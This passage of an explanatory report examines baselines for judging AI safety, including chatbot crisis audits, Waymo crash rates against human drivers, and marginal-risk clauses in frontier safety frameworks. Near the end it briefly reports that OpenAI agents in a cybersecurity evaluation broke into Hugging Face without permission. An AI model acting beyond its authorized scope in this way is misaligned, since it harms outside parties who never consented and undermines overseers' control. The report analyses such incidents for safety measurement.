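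Results for delusions show the opposite. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), human raters assessed how five models responded during the same long conversation with a delusional user. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini scored worse than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Shen and colleagues found no clear difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they used single messages, while the later study tested GPT-5.2 over 116 turns.

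A new version can also be better than the old one in one part of a reply and worse in another. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that the AI testing group Transluce found helpful and harmful content increasingly appearing together. A chatbot might urge someone to seek support and then supply the dangerous material they asked for. If a scorer adds one point for the referral and subtracts one for the material, the reply gets the same score as one that did neither.

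### Web search as the earlier software

For factual questions, chatbots often replace search engines. Experiments comparing the two measure what people believe afterwards, so they come closer to showing an effect on users than audits of replies do. In the experiments on crime and vaccines, people who used ChatGPT ended up about as well informed as people who searched the web. Tappin reports that a later British study found the same with more advanced chatbots and more topics, including climate change and immigration. This makes it less likely that the first result was specific to one model or subject.

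In another experiment, fact-checks written by ChatGPT (using GPT-3.5) were less effective at helping people tell true headlines from false ones than fact-checks designed by researchers. But few readers have a professional fact-check for every headline, so web search is usually the more realistic baseline.

The web search baseline is also changing. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, and search engines show AI summaries above their results, so an experiment that compares chatbots with web search may be comparing one AI system with another. To compare chatbots with the search engines of a few years ago, researchers would have to hide the summaries, but then the baseline would no longer be what people would use today instead of a chatbot.

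### From test scores to real conversations

Audits concentrate on difficult messages, so a failure rate in a test isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of dangerous messages, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such a message. It then fails on a dangerous message in about one conversation in 10,000. The denominator is dangerous messages for the first rate and all conversations for the second. The first is more relevant to a person in crisis, while a company would need the second to estimate how many failures to expect.

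Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash's test results with 20,000 real conversations. They found three conversations in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources, but none in which a user at risk of suicide went without them. The three are 0.015% of all the conversations and 0.38% of those that an AI judge had flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-harm.

Both figures are far below Ash's failure rates on some of the tests, but the tests left out a safeguard used in the real conversations, a separate program that checks for signs of risk and displays crisis resources. The researchers sent clinicians only conversations that the AI judge had flagged and this program had missed. If both missed a suicidal user, no clinician saw the conversation, so Stamatis and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.

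## Driverless cars against human drivers

Driverless cars are easier to compare with a baseline than chatbots are. A crash has a date and a place, companies can count miles, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. In 2024 Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, concluded that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as human drivers. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, reported that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The two findings differ mostly because each side counted different crashes.

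### Building a human benchmark

Traffic researchers call the human crash rate a benchmark, calculated as the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes divided by the miles humans drove. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) describe in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* how to match both numbers to the driving that Waymo's cars do. They all work for Waymo, but they used public crash reports, so outsiders can check the counts.

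Waymo's cars stayed off freeways in the period studied, so researchers exclude freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. They also compare the cars with human drivers in the same places, because crash rates vary by location. In 2022 police recorded 5.86 crashed vehicles per million miles on San Francisco's surface streets and 3.39 on Los Angeles's, compared with 4.10 nationally.

The types of vehicle compared should match too. Kusano and colleagues left out trucks and buses because Waymo runs only passenger cars. The IIHS researchers could not separate human miles by vehicle type, so they included all vehicles. This matters little because passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles.

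Comparing crash rates from the same years matters because the human rate changes, sometimes for reasons unrelated to driving. In IIHS's figures for Phoenix, it rose from 4.21 crashes per million miles in 2022 to 5.55 in 2024. The number of crashes barely changed, but the official estimate of miles driven fell from 25.9 billion to 19.8 billion. The researchers suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage.

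A comparison can also easily go wrong by counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet reports every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

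The reporting threshold is the hardest part to match. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report driverless car crashes under a rule called the Standing General Order. Until June 2025 that included any property damage, however slight. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona, and many don't report even those crashes. Researchers can either discard the company's minor crashes or add an estimate of the human crashes that nobody reported:

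corrected rate = police-reported rate ÷ (1 − share not reported)

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Adjusting for this raises the Phoenix rate from 1.24 police-reported injury crashes per million miles to about 1.8 (1.24 ÷ 0.68). NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property go unreported, so the same adjustment multiplies their rate by 2.5. Another study estimated 84%, which would multiply it by more than six.

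Benchmarks for minor crashes are very uncertain. In San Francisco, Waymo reported 16.5 crashes of any severity per million miles, 57% more than the corrected police benchmark of 10.5. But researchers who put cameras and sensors in human-driven cars there, mostly ride-hailing vehicles, counted 64.9 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 70% below that, even with its parked cars included. The 64.9 figure probably includes curb bumps that did no damage. Kusano and colleagues think it is too early to draw conclusions about minor crashes.

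### The dispute over national police data

Cummings compared all the crashes Waymo had reported in California with a national rate of police-reported crashes. Kusano and colleagues replied that this comparison includes even minor crashes for Waymo but only the more serious ones for human drivers. Their figures for San Francisco show how the result changes as such mismatches are removed.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Rates per million miles | Rate ratio |
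|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | Police-reported, national | 16.5 and 4.10 | 4.0 |
| All reports | Police-reported, San Francisco | 16.5 and 5.86 | 2.8 |
| All reports | San Francisco, corrected for unreported crashes | 16.5 and 10.5 | 1.6 |
| Police-reported only | Police-reported, San Francisco | 1.7 and 5.86 | 0.29 |

The last ratio comes from only three Waymo crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95. Across all cities, Waymo had 15 police-reported crashes in 7.1 million miles, 55% fewer per mile than human drivers. Cummings's data also mixed cars with and without safety drivers.

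Waymo has an obvious interest in this correction, but the main point holds because the reporting rules do differ. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about regulatory data in general. Crash reports can be accurate and useful for spotting defects but unsuitable for comparing one kind of driver with another.

Which human drivers are used for comparison matters as well. According to the trucking magazine Land Line, another study by Cummings put human drivers at 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-interstate roads, and rideshare drivers at nearly 1,400. Rideshare drivers do the same job as Waymo's cars, so they are the closest thing here to an active comparator. But part of that sixfold gap may come from reporting, because ride-hailing companies have to report crashes that private drivers can leave unreported. In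 an analysis that Kusano and colleagues cite, San Francisco's human ride-hailing drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 14.1, only 9% fewer. It is unclear how minor a crash those companies had to report.

### The Insurance Institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The rates in the table are police-reportable crashes per million miles.

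| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means almost nothing. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

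Almost all the uncertainty in the overall result comes from Waymo's small number of crashes. With 64 crashes, the confidence interval for the rate ratio is 0.25 to 0.40, and millions more human crashes would hardly narrow it. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* questions the result because Waymo had so few crashes compared with the 24 million that US police recorded in those years, but the size of that gap adds almost no uncertainty.

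The human rate in the last row weights each city by how much people drive there, although Waymo drives mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Weighting the cities by Waymo's miles instead puts Waymo's rate 67% below the human rate, and matching each year as well puts it 69% below, so the choice of weighting has little effect.

### How the coders decided which crashes counted

Teoh and colleagues had to make driverless and human crashes comparable without knowing which human crashes had gone unreported. They began with 1,692 federal records from all driverless car companies, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not on public roads, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving, which left 736.

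For each incident, the three researchers read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on it. At least two of them had to agree on the answer, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the incidents.

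Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736, with 25 rated "yes", 39 "maybe" and 308 "no". Its result depends heavily on which of these count:

| Reports counted | Crashes | Rate per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (used in the study) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All reports | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

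The last row has the same mismatch as Cummings's comparison. Waymo's true rate would equal the human rate only if the coders had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 "no" cases, or 45%. That many errors seem unlikely, but fewer could change the size of Waymo's advantage.

Two rough checks suggest the advantage could be slightly smaller. The federal data record police involvement in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. If those shares apply to Waymo, police were involved in about 83 of its crashes, a rate 59% below the human rate. However, police involvement doesn't always lead to a report.

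The other check comes from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), where "ADS" stands for automated driving system. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the descriptions, and it rated 26.8% of them as "yes" or "maybe", compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If Waymo's count increased by the same proportion, its rate would be 61% lower than the human rate.

Both methods depend on what companies write. Jang found that the descriptions often leave out facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. For 18% of crashes where an airbag deployed, the model answered "no" because the description didn't mention the airbag. The human coders also had the structured data, so they were less likely to make that mistake.

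### Waymo's own figures

Waymo (2026) announced newer results on September 24, covering 271 million driverless miles through June. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars, compared with 3.77 for the human baseline. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

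The human rate of 3.77 includes the 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without it, Waymo's advantage would be 74%. Waymo made no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and those were also 82% less common. This is good evidence that the correction did not create the advantage.

The human benchmark for San Francisco is much less settled. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The table compares Waymo's current San Francisco rate, also 0.67, with four versions of the human rate.

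| Human injury benchmark for San Francisco | Rate per million miles | Waymo's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wider urban area, police-reported | 1.27 | 47% |
| San Francisco County, police-reported | 3.98 | 83% |
| County, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 | 88% |
| Waymo's current benchmark, also weighted toward the areas where its cars drive | 6.71 | 90% |

The four rates come from different studies and cover somewhat different years and vehicles, so the differences between them are approximate. But the largest change comes from narrowing the reference class from the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, to the county. The county is the better match because Waymo's cars drove roughly within it during the IIHS study.

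The same issue affects IIHS's finding that Waymo's police-reportable crashes in San Francisco were only 35% less common than human drivers'. Using the county's 2022 rate of 5.86 instead of the wider area's 2.40 raises that figure to 73%, close to the results for Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo may therefore be doing better in San Francisco than the IIHS study suggests.

Waymo's extra adjustment for neighborhoods seems reasonable, since busy areas have more crashes per mile. It doesn't account for time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo says human crash rates are generally higher late at night. If its cars drive an unusually large share of their miles at night, they would probably compare better with human drivers on a benchmark matched by hour.

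### Insurance claims and newer cars

Researchers who compare insurance claims don't have to judge which crashes someone would have reported to the police. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), the study found that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

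| Human baseline | Property-damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars in the same areas | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Newest human-driven cars | 86% lower | 90% lower |

The newest cars were models from 2018 to 2021, many with features such as automatic emergency braking. Using them as the baseline addresses the objection that Waymo benefits from being compared with old cars. Waymo's advantage in property-damage claims fell only from 88% to 86%, but this implies that the newest cars had about 14% fewer of these claims than human-driven cars in general. The percentage changed little because Waymo's rate was so low.

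The injury result is imprecise because it rests on only two claims. Waymo would have had about 25 at the rate for all human drivers, but two claims are compatible with a true reduction of only about 70%. Claims also leave out crashes that nobody blamed on the Waymo car, which the IIHS study includes.

All these baselines include drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that the average driver is too low a standard. This objection is about how safe the cars should be, not whether researchers measured the difference correctly.

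### Freeways and new cities

None of these results covers freeways. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways. Waymo has begun driving on them, but its published comparison still covers only surface streets. Freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights but much higher speeds, so a good record on city streets is weak evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways.

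The results may not apply to new cities or new software either. In the paper on insurance pricing, Jang estimates how much an insurer should rely on each city's own record when predicting Waymo's crashes there. The data cover 116 million miles in four cities, but by Jang's estimate a city's own record should get only 12% to 46% of the weight, with pooled data getting the rest. In a city with no record, an insurer would have only the pooled data, and none of the four cities gets much snow.

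### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in IIHS's set of police-reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Six of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with an occupied one.

We can estimate the effect of empty cars. If unknown outcomes are counted as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo had 21 such crashes, a rate 75% below the human one. If crashes of empty Waymo cars had led to injuries as often as those of occupied ones, there would have been about 29, a rate 66% below the human one. Empty cars therefore explain part of Waymo's advantage but not most of it. Airbags also deploy in empty Waymo cars, which is another reason the airbag results are useful.

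Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver wants to know the risk in an occupied car. A city counting injured people can treat empty cars as a real benefit, as long as they do not add too much traffic.

The crash rate also depends on whether empty miles are counted. Suppose 48% of Waymo's miles were empty, the same as the share of its crashes that happened without a passenger. Waymo would then drive about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger, and its police-reportable crashes per occupied mile would be 39% below the human rate instead of 68%. A private car is the right comparison for this figure only if the passenger would otherwise have driven, since human taxis also drive empty between fares.

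The result could change further if robotaxis replace trips that people would not have made by car. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* acknowledges that a robotaxi might replace a train journey, which is safer than either kind of car. The right baseline for that trip is the train rather than a human driver.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Road deaths are so rare that small differences in counting can reverse the comparison. The Argument criticizes a Bloomberg article by David Zipper for comparing human deaths per mile with Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes per mile. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles, which makes Waymo look worse than human drivers.

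But a crash that kills one person often involves several vehicles. If every vehicle is counted, human drivers are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so Waymo looks slightly better. In one of Waymo's two fatal crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of cars stopped at a light, including a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Two crashes are too few to make either comparison reliable, because one more would raise Waymo's rate by half.

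IIHS's data give a more local benchmark. Human drivers in the four areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over its 271 million miles. The table shows roughly how many miles Waymo would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction at the usual 5% significance level.

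| True reduction in fatal-crash involvement | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 330 million |
| 50% | 1.1 billion |
| 20% | 8 billion |

Waymo would pass 330 million miles before the end of 2026 if it kept up its pace from the first half of the year. Human drivers would be in about seven fatal crashes over that distance. For the difference to be statistically significant, Waymo could have been in no more than two, and it had already been in two by September 2025.

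Waymo publishes a combined figure for deaths and serious injuries. Its cars had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 that it would expect for human drivers. That makes a large increase in deaths unlikely, but it can't establish the size of any reduction.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash.

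Jang used a language model to sort federal reports from all driverless car companies into the crash types that NHTSA uses for a national sample of police-reported crashes. Under every definition of a reportable crash, two types made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

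These ratios compare shares of crashes, not risks. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles and a driverless fleet has ten, and that one crash in each group happens while turning. Turning crashes make up 10% of the fleet's crashes and 25% of the human drivers', a ratio of 0.4. Yet the fleet has turning crashes just as often as human drivers do, and its total crash rate is two and a half times as high.

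Jang also compared how often driverless cars hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. Across all human drivers the two are equal, since every two-car rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. For driverless cars the ratio was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Jang used how often a car is hit from behind as a substitute for mileage, because a car that spends more time in traffic gives other drivers more chances to hit it.

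That assumption fails if a driverless car brakes so abruptly that other drivers hit it unusually often. The ratio would then make the car look safer even though it was causing more crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 13 times and hit the car in front twice, a ratio of 0.15. They were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, though the interval just includes no difference. There is therefore no sign that abrupt braking explains Waymo's low ratio.

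No such check is possible for the other companies. With Waymo excluded, the ratio is 0.14, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. Selecting the right crashes also takes care, because companies fill in the driver field of the federal form differently. Waymo enters "None", while its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who searched only for "None" would find 455 Waymo crashes and just one from another company.

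How Cruise compares with human drivers depends heavily on how many miles its cars drove, a figure that is missing. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars before the company stopped driverless service in October 2023. The cars' crash rate would have matched the study's human average if they had driven 10 million miles, and Waymo's rate if they had driven 32 million. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car.

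## Added risk as a test for the most capable AI models

Crash rates work for driverless cars because crashes are common enough to count. The worst harms people fear from the most capable AI models, such as a biological attack, are too rare for that. Developers therefore often ask how much danger a new model adds to what already exists, which they call marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

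Added risk is a risk difference, so its size depends on the baseline. Companies choose their own baselines in their safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with a framework referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

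### Three baselines in company documents

The frameworks use three main baselines: a world without modern AI, today's tools (such as web search), and models that rivals have already released. The clauses below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft.

| Company | What it is deciding | Wording | Baseline |
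|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Whether a model is dangerous for cyberattacks | "without generative AI" | No AI |
| Anthropic | Whether a model could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons | "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | AI of 2023 |
| Amazon | Whether a model is dangerous for weapons or cyberattacks | "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Today's tools |
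| Microsoft | Whether a model has a dangerous capability | "including currently available open-weights models" | Today's tools and downloadable models |
| OpenAI | Whether to relax safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | Rivals' models |
| Anthropic | Whether to proceed when risk across the industry is high | "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems" | Rivals' models |

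Anthropic appears twice because it uses an early baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a later one to decide whether to go ahead anyway. Similarly, Google DeepMind may lower the security around a model if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security. A model can therefore count as dangerous by the early baseline and still add little risk by the later one.

Over time, the baseline of today's tools also becomes the third baseline. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of whether a model helps people with dangerous tasks typically compare it with internet search. But search engines now include AI summaries, and Microsoft counts downloadable models among existing tools.

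Meta's 2025 framework has a stricter test, in which a model is critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each make the same attack possible, neither would meet this definition. The same problem arises with the three similar chatbots, since each does harm that the others would have done.

### The case for measuring added risk

Judging a model by absolute risk, the total danger that remains with the model in use, can attribute dangers to it that would exist anyway. If scammers would have stolen $100 million with or without a chatbot, the chatbot added nothing to the losses, even if it wrote their emails. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that downloadable models add little risk if they only replicate capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy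 and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise concentrates on models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools."

Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely a biological attack is, but researchers can test whether people plan one better with a model than with a search engine. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is a sensible test in general, and object mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline.

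*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors using marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but recommends setting limits on the risk difference rather than the rate ratio. The same percentage rise means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks.

There is also a case for using rivals as the baseline. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

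Both companies attach conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce any change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. These conditions make the reasoning easier to check, but they don't limit the total risk.

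### How small increases build up

Suppose some harm costs $1 billion a year without AI. Companies agree to release a model only if it raises the harm by less than 5% from its level just before the release. Five companies then each release a model that raises it by 2%.

| Releases so far | Harm per year ($ million) | Increase from the level before | Increase from no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – |
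| 1 | 1,020 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1,040 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 1,061 | 2% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1,082 | 2% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 1,104 | 2% | 10.4% |

Every release passes, but the total harm rises 10.4%. If the companies had applied the same 5% limit to the level without AI, the third release would have failed. With the moving baseline, about 35 releases could double the harm without any company breaking the rule.

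*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers are inconsistent about stating which baseline they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call the pattern a "boiling frog" dynamic. They add that companies have no shared baseline, and that comparing a model with competitors' models can create a false sense of safety.

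Part of the problem, in their view, is that most AI companies define their limits by what a model can do, and rarely by how likely and how severe a harm is. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. Because that limit is fixed, an aircraft maker can't meet it by pointing to a more dangerous rival. European railways do compare new systems with existing ones, but a new system must be at least as safe.

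*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score because the company allowed risk increases relative to competitors. No company scored above 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify.

Matching a careless rival can also add more risk than a company expects. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the rival's model, may struggle to switch to it, or may do more damage by using both models together. The company also has to judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside. Even for its own model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not say for certain in 2025 whether it had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

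The total harm from accidents depends on how many users a model has. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and harms 10 per million, or 100 people. A larger company's chatbot has 200 million users and harms 2 per million, or 400 people. If the larger company relaxed its safeguards to the rival's level, its chatbot would harm 2,000 people. It would be no worse than the rival's per user, but the total number of people harmed by the two chatbots would rise from 500 to 2,100.

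### Separating harm without AI from harm AI adds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common method that would let outsiders compare companies. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

For each type of attack, the expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the harm per success. The added risk is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack. In an invented example, criminals make 100,000 attempts a year without AI, 1% succeed, and each success costs $50,000, so the harm is $50 million. With AI, they make 120,000 attempts and 1.5% succeed, so the harm is $90 million and AI adds $40 million.

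If models already on the market account for $38 million of the $40 million, a company using its rivals' models as the baseline could report that its new model adds only $2 million. Under the proposed method, it would report the full $40 million. If it published all three amounts ($50 million without AI, $38 million from existing models and $2 million from its own), readers could see both its own contribution and the total.

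The baseline without AI also has a weakness, because it can count the same harm more than once. If five interchangeable models each made the extra attacks possible, each would appear to add $40 million in harm, for a total of $200 million, but withdrawing all five would prevent only $40 million. A regulator trying to limit total harm should therefore calculate the added harm for the whole industry before dividing responsibility among companies.

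Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how a company releases a model. They assign a factor of 1 to public access through the company's own service, less than 1 to restricted access, and potentially more than 1 to downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. These factors, like the attack volumes and success rates in their risk model, are illustrative assumptions.

The baseline is uncertain. It is an estimate from early 2026 that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 2% increase would be $10 billion at the central estimate, but could be from $2 billion to $20 billion across the interval. Criminals were already using AI by then, so the figure probably includes some of the harm that the method is supposed to count separately.

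That problem will get worse as more attackers use AI, because researchers will have to rely on older cases or guess what recent ones would have looked like without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the baseline from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues find too little evidence to propose any numerical limit.

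They treat AI that speeds up AI research differently, by asking whether progress has broken from its earlier trend. Anthropic also uses a trend, and its July 2026 revision shows how much this choice matters. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI's help, but AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the speed compared with what would otherwise have happened, but Anthropic would not consider its threshold crossed, because progress is no faster than before. It reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a rapid acceleration.

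### Replacing one of two reviewers

When an organization replaces a person with AI, it can compare the two arrangements directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a government pilot that did this for tenders, the bids that suppliers submit for public contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. The study is an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

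Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers measured how often or how far the two reviewers in a pair disagreed. One pair was two humans and the other was a human and an AI. Both pairs assessed 200 synthetic bids. Inconsistency was 3.0% for the two humans and 2.8% for the human and the AI, a marginal risk of −0.2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that pairing a human with the AI is no worse than using two humans, and slightly better.

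A sample of 200 bids is far too small to show that 2.8% inconsistency is a real improvement on 3%. The study doesn't define these percentages precisely, and 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, so the figure can't be a simple count of bids. If the percentages behave roughly like simple proportions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse. Inconsistency would have to rise from 3% to about 10% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a real difference of 0.2 points would take about 110,000 bids for each pair, though a matched analysis might need somewhat fewer because both pairs assessed the same bids.

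The study also set an acceptance limit of 5%, but compared it with the new pair's inconsistency of 2.8% instead of with the difference between the pairs. A 5-point limit on the difference would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, and the rough interval above would fall within that limit. If inconsistency itself must stay below 5%, it can rise by only 2 points, and the interval does not rule out a larger increase.

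Consistent scores aren't necessarily right, either, since two reviewers with the same bias will agree. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, note that organizations often consider long-standing processes safe by convention, without having measured how well they work. A pair of human reviewers is still a sensible baseline for deciding whether to replace one of them with an AI, but matching that baseline shows only that the AI fits into the existing process.

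A moving baseline is more dangerous when studies are as small as this one. A study of this size would miss an increase in inconsistency from 3% to 5% about five times in six. An organization that tested each software update only against the previous version could therefore approve several such increases in a row without ever finding a significant difference.

### Agents with no obvious comparison group

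For cyberattacks and tenders, people were doing the same thing before AI. But autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also cause harm nobody asked for. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios where people lose control of an AI system have no "baseline".

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One possible baseline for judging this incident is a human insider, such as a security tester with the same assignment and access. This baseline would suit a company deciding whether people or agents should do the work. The company would need to know how often human testers in similar exercises attacked an outside company without permission. Such cases are probably rare, and employers have reasons to keep them quiet. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025)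 argue in *Position* that human baselines in AI evaluations need to be more rigorous and transparent, which would be especially hard to achieve here.

Earlier software is a less useful baseline. A conventional scanning program checks the computers someone tells it to check, so it should almost never break into another company unprompted, but it also can't do most of what the agents do. The previous generation of agents is more comparable. That baseline would show whether a new model is safer than the last, but it would change with each release.

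For Hugging Face, the natural baseline is zero, because these agents would not have broken in without the evaluation. Zero is the best baseline for harm to outsiders who never agreed to take part, but it doesn't help a company choose between agents and human testers, since neither can guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

As with driverless cars, agents could match the human rate of harm per hour and still do more harm in total. At one unauthorized break-in per 10 million hours of work, a company would expect one a year from 5,000 employees working 2,000 hours each, but about 88 from 100,000 agents running around the clock.

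## Which baseline a safety standard should use

Whether a driverless car is safe enough depends on how much harm people should have to accept, not only on whether it crashes less often than human drivers. Legislators and engineers have already decided how much harm is acceptable from trains, cars and medical devices, and each decision includes a baseline.

### At least as safe as the existing system

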